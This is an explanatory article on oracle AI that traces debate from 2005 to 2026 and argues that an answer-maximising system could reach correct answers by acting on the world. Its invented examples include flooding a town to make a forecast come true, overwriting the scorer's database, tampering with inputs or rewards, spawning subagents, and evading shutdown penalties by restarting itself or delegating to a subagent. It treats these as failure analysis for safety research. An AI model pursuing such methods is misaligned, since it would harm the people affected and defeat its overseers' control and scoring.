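# Specifying which methods an oracle AI may use to reach its answers

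## What is an oracle AI, and why do its methods matter?

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system meant to affect the world only by answering questions. It does not place orders, send messages to other people or move machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a web forum that has hosted much of the debate about such systems. Most of that debate concerns systems far more intelligent than any person. Their appeal is that people would benefit from what the system can work out but still decide for themselves what to do with it.

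Computer scientists were already using the word "oracle" for an imaginary black box that solves a given problem instantly, as a commenter pointed out under *Oracle*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. Unlike that imaginary box, which has no method, an oracle AI is a physical machine that has to work out its answers. It may compute for a long time, look things up, run experiments or ask people. Some ways of getting an answer could do harm, even before anybody reads it.

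### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with two other kinds of AI, the genie and the sovereign. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the chapter for a reading group, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be far in the future.

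Suppose a town's water supply is contaminated. An oracle, asked what to do, provides a repair plan. A genie, told to fix the supply, replaces the pipes and stops. A sovereign with the objective of clean water replaces the pipes, then moves on to the reservoir and the farms upstream without waiting for orders. A reader of Grace's summary classed pocket calculators (Bostrom's own example) and search engines as oracles, industrial robots as genies, and automated trading systems and self-driving cars as sovereigns. This classification is loose, since a self-driving car takes its destination from a passenger, which makes it look much like a genie.

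Bostrom's own categories are not sharply separated either. According to Grace, he says that the distinction between genies and sovereigns is fine, and that each kind of AI could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they could ultimately do. Arbital goes further and classifies an oracle as a genie that takes only one type of order, "answer this". This classification is useful in practice because people naturally wonder how a genie will carry out an order, but easily forget to ask how an oracle will reach its answer.

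### From question to answer

Designers need a way to grade an oracle's answers, and the obvious choice is a scoring rule, a formula that gives each answer a number according to how correct it was. For example, a newspaper could grade a weather forecaster who states a probability p of rain tomorrow. A common penalty is (p − x)², where x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. A forecast of 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over many days, the forecaster does best by stating the probabilities she believes.

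To produce good answers, the system also needs a world model, an internal picture of how things are and what causes what. A commuter's model of her town lets her know, without going to look, that the bridge will be jammed at half past five. The system needs an optimiser too, a process that searches among possibilities for those that score highly by some criterion. A car's navigation system, for example, compares routes by expected travel time and shows the quickest. If that route passes a school at closing time, its ranking doesn't change unless somebody has included schools in the criterion.

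The method is everything the system does, inside and outside its computer, between receiving a question and having its answer scored. A pupil who has to find the population of a nearby town, for example, can open an atlas, phone the town hall or copy from the next desk. She may get the same number each way, and a teacher who marks only the number will give it the same mark. Phoning takes ten minutes of a clerk's time, which is a harmless example of a side effect, a change that the system causes in the world other than its users receiving the answer. The method also includes anything the system does after answering but before scoring. If a forecaster makes a prediction on Monday about Friday, something the forecaster does on Wednesday can affect whether it comes true.

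A system that puts these parts together in the most direct way is an answer-maximising system: it picks whatever course of action it expects to give its answer the highest score for correctness. Its designers will have in mind some set of allowable methods, meaning the methods they are willing to have it use. But the scoring rule need not contain any trace of that set. Jie Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, a theoretical paper on programs that consult AI systems, writes the score for an ordinary task as a function

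S: X × Y → [0, 1],

where X is the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. The function takes a question and an answer and returns a number between 0 and 1. It has no third argument for how the answer came about. Wang does widen the account for tasks in which the system can alter files or databases: there, success depends on the state in which the system leaves them as well as on the output. That is a reasonable repair when somebody can list the resources and say which end states are acceptable, as with a folder of code. It is much less clear how anyone would write the list for a system whose actions could reach well beyond one folder.

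### How the idea developed, 2005 to 2012

The idea that an oracle's goal might be easy to specify dates back to at least December 2005, when Michael Wilson wrote on the SL4 mailing list that an oracle was Bostrom's preferred way to build advanced AI. Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, replied that "preferred" might be too strong, but argued for the approach. The rival plan came from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted an AI to act on humanity's "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would wish for if they knew more and had thought longer. Bostrom found it easier to specify the goal of answering a question under a few simple constraints, such as a time limit and a fixed set of circuits, than the goal of remaking the world in line with that volition. An oracle's owners could ask it for cancer drugs, and before building something more ambitious, they could ask it what would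 happen if they did.

Wilson had worried that an oracle asked for a plan of action would act on the world through whoever followed the plan. Bostrom accepted that an unwise person might ask dangerous questions, but replied that the same person would presumably otherwise build an unsafe world-changing AI directly. This exchange is about what people do with an oracle's answers. The oracle's methods can cause harm before there is an answer, even when a careful person asks a harmless question. Bostrom touched on this problem when he said that an oracle would work *if* someone could specify safe rules against outcomes such as the conversion of the universe into "computronium", matter rearranged to do computation. He called these "rather crude failure modes", so he seems to have expected that such rules could be found.

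Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, thought oracle AIs were not within easy reach. He had often heard that a machine which only answers questions needs no goals, and he replies that such a system still has to decide how to think. It has to plan what to find out, summarise what it observes, and pick one answer from an enormous number of possible ones. Very few arrangements of a computer's memory amount to a good answer to a hard question, so some process has to steer towards those few. A process that does this well enough is a powerful optimiser, even if its makers call it something else.

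He argued that people miss this because they don't notice the steering in their own case. When someone asks the time and gets the reply "7:30", no goal seems to be involved. Yet the person who answered wanted to at some level, so he turned his head, a skill he learned as an infant, and looked at a watch he had bought. The reply was only the last of many steps. Similarly, saying that an AI "only answers questions" describes its output, which is compatible with almost any way of producing it.

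This argument makes a good case that an oracle must contain a search, but it does not by itself show that the search ranges over actions in the world. A chess program searches only over chess moves, and an oracle's search might likewise stay within calculations. Yudkowsky did not call oracles impossible, but he concluded that getting one to do nothing to the outside world except answer, in the way its programmers meant, is a large technical problem, about as deep as the ones the oracle was supposed to get around.

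The same disagreement came up in a 2011 conversation published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011). Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky saw no reason why a computer able to calculate the results of possible actions could not report them instead of acting on them. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, answered that the main challenge is to make the process of calculating the answer completely safe, so that the machine does not, for example, turn the planet into computing material ("computronium") to produce or check its answer. Both could be right, because Karnofsky was talking about what the computer does with its answer and Tallinn about how it gets there.

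A year later, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the subject its first long academic treatment in *Thinking inside the box*, a peer-reviewed article in *Minds and Machines*. They defined an oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions" and reviewed the proposed ways of controlling it. They concluded that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. Seven years after one of the three had sent the mailing-list message, the simple constraints had still not settled the matter.

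### Limits on reach and limits on aims

Proposals for controlling an oracle either limit what it can do or shape its goals. Bostrom's book calls these approaches capability control and motivation selection. They can be used together, just as most banks hire cashiers they trust and still don't give them the key to the vault.

An oracle can be kept in a box: a computer in a sealed room, with no network connection and a single channel for text. Its designers then don't need to know what the system is aiming at, since it can affect very little either way. But an oracle is useless if nobody can question it or receive its answers, so the box must have at least an input and an output, as LessWrong's entry notes, with people using them. Yudkowsky granted for argument's sake that the box would hold, but objected that human beings "are not secure systems" and that a clever enough text could talk its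 reader into things. A box also limits what the oracle can learn. Without access to the web, it answers from the information it already holds, though even Bostrom's sketch of 2005 allowed the machine some sources of information. Still, a box suits an oracle better than it suits a genie, which has to act in the world to do its job. In Grace's summary, Bostrom advises anyone planning to contain a genie tightly to consider asking for blueprints instead.

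Shaping the aims means choosing the system's goals or scoring rule so that it sees no benefit in using methods outside the allowed ones. If this works, it keeps working even when containment fails. According to LessWrong's entry, a very intelligent system can gain influence through even a narrow channel, so an oracle with goals is safe only if those goals are fully compatible with human ones, and anyone who could achieve that could build a friendly AI instead. This argument seems too quick, because it assumes that nobody can design a goal narrow enough to be safe without capturing all human values. The whole case for oracles since 2005 has rested on the hope that somebody can.

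Arbital observes that people often assume an oracle is boxed, and sometimes treat the study of oracles as the study of boxed oracles. This is unfortunate because a box only limits how far a bad method can reach, and doesn't determine which methods the system will look for. Those methods become a pressing concern as soon as someone opens the box to make the system more useful.

### The sealed oracle and today's assistants

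As of 2026, developers had not built the box that was meant to confine an oracle AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents as systems that pursue goals using tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser, with much less human oversight than before. Many of these agents look like question-answering systems. Of the 30 deployed agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 12 are chat applications with extensive access to tools.

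Wang distinguishes passive oracles from agentic ones. A passive oracle has the same distribution of possible responses each time it receives a given query, and it does not interact with any environment on its own. An agentic oracle may break a query into parts, query other models, run tools, change files, check the results and start again. The program that sent the query sees only the final response. Even when two queries and their answers are similar in length, one may involve a brief lookup and the other a long autonomous search, and the caller may learn of the difference only from the bill. A wrong response from a passive oracle usually means only that the caller has to query again, whereas an agentic oracle can take a step, such as deleting the only copy of a file, that makes the task impossible for anyone to complete.

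OpenAI's ChatGPT shows how quickly a system that answers questions can gain the ability to act. In July 2026 the company launched a mode called ChatGPT Work and recommended the older Chat mode to people who just wanted an answer. *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (Willison, 2026) tested the differences between the two. Both could run code, but Chat's container blocked internet connections and started each session with an empty file system. By default, the cloud version of Work could apparently reach any site. It could also operate a full Chrome browser and fill in forms, keep files between sessions (Willison had accumulated 171 folders), and start sub-agents, which are further AI sessions that take on parts of the job.

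In August, then, the answering mode was still somewhat boxed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record the later changes. From 7 October, GPT-6 in the Chat tab could begin its answer while still using tools, and from 16 October the Pro version there could set several agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. In late September the company had also introduced "dots", always-on agents with their own cloud computer, which take a goal from the user and keep working on it between conversations. In Bostrom's terms, a dot is a genie with a standing order, partway to being a sovereign.

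ChatGPT is still not an answer-maximising system in the strict sense, and it is far from the superintelligence Bostrom and Yudkowsky were arguing about. Its users are also better placed in one respect than the caller in Wang's model. People with GPT-6 Pro can follow the agents' progress in the conversation and open a finished task to see what each agent did, though only after it has acted.

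## How could a system that seeks only a correct answer come to act on the world?

Today's assistants can act outside their own computers because developers gave them browsers and file systems. An oracle AI might instead act on the world because doing so can be an effective way to get an answer right. This argument is clearest for a strictly answer-maximising system.

### From the score to the method

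A policy is a complete plan of what a system will do, including how it will respond to whatever it finds along the way. When a question arrives, the system can follow any policy π from some set of possible ones. Each policy leads, with some probability, to an answer a and a fact f, where f is what the scorer finds on looking up the truth. In the simplest case, the score S(a, f) is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The expected score of a policy is then

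V(π) = Σ P(a, f | π) · S(a, f),

where the sum runs over every combination of answer and fact. With this scoring, V(π) is simply the probability that answer and fact will match if the system follows π. The system estimates that probability for each policy, using its world model, and follows the policy that comes out highest.

In P(a, f | π), both the answer and the fact can depend on the policy, although people tend to picture the fact as fixed. The system can make a match more likely by calculating a more accurate answer or by acting on the world to bring the fact closer to its answer, and both count equally in the formula. Anything that raises the chance of a match is therefore a method, whether or not the designers would allow it. This is true even if the system isn't hostile and has no aim beyond the match.

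### A river forecast

Suppose a town asks its oracle whether the river will rise above three metres tomorrow, and the oracle has three policies to choose from (all the numbers are invented). It can run its own flood model, which is right 80% of the time. It can borrow other people's computers to run a larger model, which is right 93% of the time. Or it can answer "yes" and start a small program that opens a dam upstream, after which the river rises above three metres 99.9% of the time. If the oracle is scored only on whether its answer is correct, the third policy has the highest expected score, so the oracle opens the dam and floods the town.

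This would work even if nobody read the answer until after the scoring, unlike a self-fulfilling answer, which becomes correct because people read it and react.

A more refined scoring rule does not change the choice. Under the quadratic penalty that a newspaper might use for its weather forecaster, a system that honestly reports a probability p can expect a penalty of

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

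If the oracle is 80% sure of its answer, the expected penalty is 0.16. It falls to about 0.065 with the borrowed computers and 0.001 with the dam. The rule works as its inventors intended, since the oracle still does best by reporting its true beliefs, but the ranking of the three policies stays the same. More generally, the penalty p(1 − p) is largest for a coin toss and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain, so even an honest forecaster scores better in a predictable world.

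An obvious fix is for the designers to subtract a fixed amount from the oracle's score for every hour of computing. For example, the oracle's own model might take 1 hour, the larger model 40 hours and the dam program 5 hours.

| Policy | Hours | No charge | 0.001 per hour | 0.01 per hour | 0.05 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own model | 1 | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.790 | 0.750 |
| Borrowed computers | 40 | 0.930 | 0.890 | 0.530 | −1.070 |
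| Opening the dam | 5 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.949 | 0.749 |

The oracle opens the dam in every column except the last, where using its own model scores 0.001 higher. A charge of about 0.003 per hour makes borrowing computers score worse than using its own model, but opening the dam scores worse only once the charge reaches about 0.05 per hour. At that charge, the oracle will also refuse any extra hour of honest calculation that adds less than five percentage points to its accuracy.

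A penalty for effort helps when the harmful method takes more effort. If the dam program took 200 hours, a penalty of 0.001 per hour would lower its score to 0.799, and the oracle would choose the borrowed computers. This will sometimes be the case, but there is no general reason to expect it. For example, forecasting a river takes a lot of computing, while flooding it may take one command.

Nobody knows how much computing a real oracle would spend on improving its ability to influence the world. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), a theoretical paper on predictions that influence their own outcomes, leaves the question open.

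### Routes to a correct answer

The river oracle had only three policies, but a more capable system would have many more. Most are of a few kinds: getting more computing power, making the facts easier to predict, changing the question or the scorer, and using another optimiser to do any of these.

Tallinn was worried about computing power when he remarked, in his published exchange with Karnofsky (2011), on turning the planet into computing material. An oracle could use that material to test its answer as well as to produce it, and testing has no natural end. Suppose the oracle starts with a 20% chance of error and each further check halves it. The first check adds ten percentage points to the expected score, the second adds five, and the tenth adds about 0.02. That is still a gain, so an oracle with no penalty for checking goes on to an eleventh. A penalty for effort helps somewhat here,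 since an oracle that loses 0.1 percentage points per check stops after seven.

Tallinn suggested that a safe optimiser should be "parameter-sufficing", meaning that it aims for a good enough result instead of the best one, both as a whole and in each of its parts. He thought this harder to program than plain maximising. A "good enough" target would end the checking, but it doesn't specify which method the oracle should use. If the town sets the target at 90%, the borrowed computers and the dam both meet it.

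Opening the dam is an example of making the facts easier to predict. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, includes this among the problems Bostrom raised about oracles, which can make questions about the world easier by simplifying or controlling the thing in question. The essay illustrates this with a slogan about predicting whatever is stable, which ends "All processes that are unstable we shall control." *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), another theoretical paper on predictions that affect outcomes, warns that a predictor could make the world more predictable, with possible harmful effects on inflation, crime and healthcare. Some predictable outcomes, such as steady prices, are welcome, but a score for accuracy doesn't distinguish them from harmful ones, such as prices that are easy to forecast because all the shops in a country have closed.

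An oracle can also improve its score by getting easier questions. Yudkowsky's example in *Dreams of Friendliness* is a universe filled with tiny users who ask tiny questions and receive quick answers that take little computation. This strategy makes sense only for a system that adds up its scores over many questions. A system that seeks a high score only on today's question gains nothing from an easier one tomorrow, though it could still gain by editing today's question before the scorer sees it.

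The scorer never observes the river itself. It reads a gauge, or more likely a number in a database that somebody fills from the gauge. Overwriting that number would produce a match at least as reliably as opening the dam, and it would not flood anyone, so the methods with the highest scores are not always the most destructive ones. *Some Reasons Why a Predictor Wants to Be a Consequentialist* (Lauro Langosco, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts what a camera will record. The most accurate possible version takes control of the camera's input and supplies a blank signal forever. It then has a reason to stop people from repairing the camera.

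*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a similar problem in an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. People send the agent a large reward when they are satisfied with something in the world. The agent may conclude that its goal is that state of the world or the sending of the reward. No observation can refute the second, because the two have always occurred together. This gives the agent a reason to interfere with how it gets its reward. However, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when a system gains by tampering with its reward and describes designs that remove this incentive.

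In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau mathematically analyse an agent that has to predict its next input. The agent gets 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and it chooses actions to maximise its expected total over a fixed number of future steps. Its environment contains a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets the agent rewrite its inputs before they reach it. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will use the box.

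The argument depends on how many mistakes the agent makes while it learns. The agent starts by giving each possible environment a probability ρ. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining environments, so identifying the true one takes roughly −log₂ ρ mistakes. Suppose the true environment starts with a probability of 1/1024, and all the environments that contain a delusion box have a combined probability of 1/8. The agent then needs about ten mistakes to identify the true environment but only about three to learn that it has a box, so it finds out about the box well before it understands the rest of the world. Once it believes it has a box, it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence, and from then on it makes no more mistakes and receives no more information about anything else.

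This agent is an idealisation with unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau present most of their results as arguments, not theorems. The agent also collects points over a long run of predictions, so it has more to gain from taking control of its inputs than a system that answers one question would. They also studied three other kinds of agent. An agent that collects rewards and an agent that pursues a goal defined by its observations both use the box too. The third, which seeks knowledge, doesn't use the box constantly, because it does best when its observations surprise it, and a sequence it wrote itself can't surprise it. An agent's incentive to use the box therefore depends on what it is scored on, and doesn't come from intelligence alone.

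Finally, the oracle can hand the work to a subagent, a separate optimiser that it creates or sets to work outside itself. The dam program in the river example only opened some gates. The oracle could instead start a program that searches for any way to raise the river above three metres. Such a program might open the dam, block a channel downstream or take over more computers to search for better methods. It could keep working between the answer and its scoring. If the designers measure only the oracle's own computing hours, the penalty for effort might also leave out the subagent's.

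Tallinn described a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks an oracle which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He worried that someone might connect such a program to an oracle, deliberately or through a bug. But a system that can write and run code could build the same loop around a copy of itself.

### Deciding how to think

Yudkowsky's argument that an oracle needs goals in order to decide how to think partly addresses why a system for answering questions would consider dams at all. The goal of answering questions, he argues, leads to further goals, such as choosing efficient ways to solve problems, acquiring the necessary information and improving the system's own code. An oracle can pursue each of these harmlessly inside its computer, for instance by reading its own files to acquire information. But the goal of acquiring information is also a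 reason to put sensors in the river, or to make somebody go and look.

A search over calculations alone would be harmless, so the argument needs a reason why the search would extend beyond calculations. Langosco points out that a capable predictor already makes thousands of decisions per second about which inputs to examine, which computations to run first, and whether to keep thinking or give its answer. Training has shaped all these decisions to improve its accuracy. If the system later becomes able to hack its own hardware and obtain more resources, it would naturally generalise by using that ability to improve its accuracy too. Langosco offers this as a default assumption and is not confident that it would happen.

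*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what makes neural networks work better. Networks improve when they can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, when to consult an external memory or database, and which new data to collect. Each of these choices reaches a little further out than the one before. The essay argues that there is "no hard Cartesian boundary between an algorithm & its environment", only many layers between them, and that an algorithm can do more the more layers it controls. (Descartes held that the mind is separate from the physical world.)

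The essay makes a good case that developers will have reasons to extend a system's reach one layer at a time, as they have done with chat assistants. It is weaker evidence that a system would extend its own reach through the remaining layers without developers' involvement. A network can improve its answer by selecting which words of a sentence to concentrate on, without evaluating any other way to improve it. How much planning a system needs probably also depends on the question. A decent rain forecast may need very little, while predicting what a scientist will discover over the next year may need a great deal.

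If the river oracle's own model were right 99.95% of the time, opening the dam would lower its expected score. An oracle gains most from external methods on questions it can't answer well by itself, and those are also the questions for which people would most want a superintelligent oracle.

Tallinn turned this into a test for people who believe they have designed a safe oracle. He imagined giving the oracle a very hard question, such as whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve). In his scenario, the oracle prefers a future in which the question has an answer, has powerful subsystems working towards that, and may know the laws of physics better than its designers do. He asked the designers to explain what mechanism guarantees that the computation has no harmful side effects. Karnofsky thought this a reasonable test for anyone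 worried about their oracle, though he doubted that a program that only calculates and reports would have such preferences.

### What the argument assumes

The argument has three premises, and it would fail for a system that lacked any one of them.

One premise is that the system chooses whatever it expects to score best, and that its score depends on what happens after the choice. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) examines this with diagrams in which arrows lead from a system's decision, through events in the world, to its score. It finds that a standard question-answering system has both an incentive to influence the world and the ability to do so, since people read its answers. In its example, a forecast of a share price can move the price.

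The incentive disappears if the designers compare the system's answers only with records that already exist. Opening a dam today can't change last year's river levels. Developers commonly train predictive models this way, and Karnofsky's doubt is strongest for such systems. But the incentive might reappear when people use such a model. *Joint Scoring Rules* raises the possibility that a model trained only on historical data could generalise its pursuit of accuracy to a setting where it knows it can influence the outcome. Whether it would do so depends on how training shapes the system, which the formula for the expected score doesn't describe.

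Another premise is that the system's world model includes the effects of its own activity, including its computing. If the model included none of these effects, the system would treat the fact f as the same under every policy. It would leave the dam closed even if it had access to the controls, just as a forecaster would if she were certain that nothing she did could affect the river. It would also have no reason to borrow computers, because its model wouldn't include the effect of more computing on its answers. Leaving out only some of the effects gives less protection. If the model covers the commands that the system sends to other machines but omits its own hardware, the system will not try to alter its own memory, but it may still open the dam.

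Relying on such a gap is risky because it is a mistake in the oracle's model, and designers otherwise want as few mistakes as possible. An oracle that can answer questions about computers and dams has much of the knowledge it needs to work out that it is running on a computer and can affect dams.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test for this. The experimenter tells a model that printing a certain meaningless string will modify the computer it runs on in a way that improves its score, then observes whether the model prints the string. A model that did so would be acting on a representation of the world that includes its own computer. Failure to print the string would be harder to interpret, because the model might lack that representation or might not treat the experimenter's claim as true.

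The remaining premise is that the system has a wide range of options. A pocket calculator, by contrast, has only one way to multiply two numbers. If the river oracle could choose only between using its own model and borrowing computers, it would borrow the computers, and the town would get a 93% forecast and no flood. A box is an attempt to narrow the system's options in this way.

The range of things a system can do depends on its ability as well as its equipment. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes how people can follow a chain of events from one area of life into another: a chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, and the prize money pays for a rented car to drive to the supermarket for milk. A chess program can't follow that chain past the board. For a system that can, each permitted action may be the start of many plans that its designers never considered. Langosco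 notes that a system might even act without giving an answer, by hacking the computer it runs on through its own internal activity. Making it print nothing would therefore not be enough to stop it from acting.

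## Why does a written list of forbidden or permitted methods fail?

Forbidding an oracle to open dams doesn't stop it from controlling the river in other ways. The town's designers could take 100 points off its score whenever it opens a dam. A correct answer earns only 1 point, so no gain in accuracy could make up for the penalty, and the oracle leaves the dam shut. But it still follows whichever policy has the highest expected score. Opening the dam scored well because it determined how high the river would be, and the oracle might do the same by sinking a barge across the channel downstream. The designers probably never discussed whether a sunken barge counts as a dam.

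Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives this problem its name. Of the options that the wording of a ban does not cover, the nearest unblocked strategy is the one most like the banned option. According to the article, designers should expect the problem wherever they try to remove bad behaviour by adding a penalty for each kind they have observed or foreseen.

### The cycle of bans and replacements

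Arbital's main example is an imaginary AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine. They ban every drug on the official schedule, and it considers inventing a new one. They ban forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it. Further bans lead it to pay people to administer the heroin, then to plan an advertising campaign so that people take it voluntarily. After one more ban, it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and all seems well. Once it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

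Each round has the same structure. Let Uᵢ be the scoring rule in round i and Xᵢ the option that scores highest among those the system can think of. The programmers dislike Xᵢ and write a penalty Pᵢ, which gives a new rule:

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ.

The large penalty applies only to the behaviour the programmers had in mind, so the new rules rank all other options exactly as the old ones did. If a close variant of Xᵢ ranked second, it now ranks first. If the best remaining option happens to be harmless, the system behaves well until it can find more options, and then the cycle starts again.

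Good behaviour after a ban is evidence that the best option the system can currently think of is harmless, but it is weak evidence about how a more capable version would behave. Arbital's *Patch resistance* concludes that anything programmers had to patch until it worked at one level of ability will probably break at a much higher one.

That article describes another cycle, in which programmers give an AI a shutdown function. The AI deletes the function because it can achieve more of its goals while running. When the programmers penalise deletion, it writes code that restarts it after each shutdown. When they penalise running after a shutdown, it builds a subagent to carry on its work while it is off. The happiness cycle arises because "happiness" is a crude stand-in for the complicated thing the programmers want, whereas the shutdown cycle arises because staying on is useful for almost any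 goal. A better goal might therefore not have prevented the shutdown cycle. An oracle could run into both problems, since its designers' idea of an allowable method is complicated and extra computing power is useful for answering almost any hard question.

Similarly, according to Arbital, when a government outlaws a profitable practice, people usually switch to a close variant that barely obeys the letter of the law. For example, a bar that may not sell whisky after midnight might sell raffle tickets and give every ticket holder a whisky.

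### When a list does work

Arbital lists three preconditions for the cycle. The first is that the system is doing some kind of search, so whatever led it to the banned option also leads it to similar ones. The search does not have to be good. Arbital's example is an early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid that, it may start moving the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

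The second precondition is a rich domain, which the Alignment Forum entry *rich domain* defines relative to human intelligence. A domain is rich if its possibilities are too many and too irregularly arranged for people to find all the best strategies, and if what people know about how it works does not let them easily rule out a given event. The third precondition is that the designers have no exact definition of what they want.

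A ban works in noughts and crosses, which is not a rich domain. Suppose programmers want a program never to play in the centre. The board has nine squares and fewer than 6,000 positions can arise, so the programmers can check them all and confirm that no other square serves the same purpose as the centre while falling outside the definition of "centre". The ban will hold however intelligent the program becomes, because there is no workaround for it to find.

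This is true only of the game as an abstraction. The wiki entry *logical game* describes a game whose whole universe is the board and two players, and whose rules are the laws of physics. Real games take place in a larger world. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* points out that a chess player could annoy the opponent, bribe the referees, switch the pieces while nobody is looking, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

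Chess also shows why the third precondition matters. Nobody can list all the good moves, but programmers don't have to keep patching chess programs to stop them from winning in the wrong way. Checkmate has an exact definition, so a program that pursues it within the rules is doing what its programmers want. An oracle's designers can define a correct river forecast about as precisely as checkmate, but they have no equally precise definition of an allowable method.

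Some research on oracles tries to restrict an oracle's options so drastically that its domain is narrow even for a superintelligence, as in noughts and crosses. Arbital's standard example is an oracle that deals only with what can be proved from the usual axioms of set theory. For any superintelligence with more complicated options than that, Arbital proposes assuming at least a one-in-three chance that people could not foresee all its strategies, though this figure is not estimated from data.

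### A million methods

In a rich domain, a list can be nearly complete and still give almost no protection. Suppose an oracle has a million methods for answering a question. Of these, 10,000 are harmful and score higher than the intended method, which scores highest among the rest. If the designers ban 9,990 of the harmful methods, or 99.9%, ten remain that still score higher than the intended one.

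A system that picks at random from the methods still available will choose one of the ten remaining harmful methods about once in 100,000 tries. Without the list, it would pick a harmful method once in 100 tries, so the list makes it roughly a thousand times safer. A maximiser picks a harmful method every time, with or without the list.

Many real systems are somewhere between these extremes. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, analyses "best-of-n" selection, in which a system draws n candidates at random and returns the one with the highest score. More draws expose rarer mistakes in the scoring. Applied to the million methods, best-of-n gives the following chances of a harmful choice:

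| How the system chooses | No list | 9,990 banned | 9,999 banned | All 10,000 banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method at random | 1% | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| Best of 1,000 draws | over 99.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Best of 100,000 draws | over 99.9% | 64% | 10% | 0 |
| Best of all methods | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Each extra ban helps somewhat when selection is weak, but a maximiser can use any loophole that remains. The list therefore works against a maximiser only once it closes the last loophole, and the designers have no way of knowing when it has.

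Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares this with the difference between ordinary engineering and computer security. An engineer has to find one design for a bridge that stays up. Someone designing a secure system has to find a design that withstands every attack available to the opponent, which is harder to achieve and to confirm. Anyone who writes a list of bans for a maximiser has the security designer's task, even though the maximiser isn't hostile or trying to defeat the list. It ranks the options, and the ones the designers overlooked rise to the top because they score well. Wahi makes a similar point about selection in general: keeping the highest-scoring outputs can be enough to find a scorer's weakness, without any understanding of it.

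People are also bad at looking for flaws in their own proposals. Arbital gives the example of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data would do science and create art. Both do make the world easier to compress, but the AI would score far higher by building subagents that send it encrypted streams of zeros and then reveal the key, which would let it compress a mass of apparently random data to almost nothing. Arbital suggests that Schmidhuber's mind was reluctant to look for such an option. A list of bans has the same limitation because it includes only the methods its writers thought of.

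An extra ban can even make things worse. Overwriting the recorded water level floods nobody, but if the designers forbid the river oracle to do that, it may open the dam instead.

The example assumes that many harmful methods outscore the intended one. On easy questions, few would, so the designers might be able to list them all.

### Permitting instead of forbidding

Arbital recommends restricting the system to a set of approved strategies instead of allowing everything conceivable except what is banned. A missing ban can lead to a flood, whereas forgetting to approve a useful method only deprives the town of that method. If the designers examined 500 methods one by one and permitted only those, a maximiser would have nothing harmful to choose, provided the designers had understood all 500.

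But new questions need new calculations, and nobody can examine each of them in advance. The designers of a general-purpose oracle therefore have to permit *kinds* of method and decide how broad each kind is. The wiki entry *conservative concept* illustrates the choice with numbers. Suppose a teacher has a category in mind and confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it. A pupil could conclude that the category is all odd numbers, or, in order of increasing narrowness, odd numbers from 3 to 19, primes from 3 to 19, or just those four numbers. The narrowest guess is the least likely to include something the teacher would reject, but it also excludes 7, which may well belong. Similarly, an oracle with very narrow permissions might be unable to use a better flood model because nobody had approved one like it.

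### Bostrom's specification, clause by clause

The goal Bostrom proposed in 2005 is mostly a list of permissions. The oracle is to find the most accurate answer it can within five seconds, by "shuffling electrons in these circuits" and consulting "these sources of information", and print the result on ten pages. He introduced this goal with "something like", so it was a sketch, but it is still a good test of this approach because each clause sounds clear.

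The five-second limit restricts how long the oracle calculates, but not how long the effects last. A command to open a dam takes a fraction of a second to send, and a program the oracle starts in the fourth second could run for a year. Like a charge for computing time, the limit may hinder the flood model more than the dam program. But it does give the oracle less time to discover harmful methods, which would matter a great deal for a slow system and much less for a fast one.

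A clause that permits the oracle to shuffle electrons in certain circuits allows every program the machine could run. Electrons move through those circuits when the oracle runs its flood model, but also when it works out which wording would most alarm the engineer at the dam or runs a second optimiser. The clause describes physical events without specifying the computation they carry out, which is what the designers care about.

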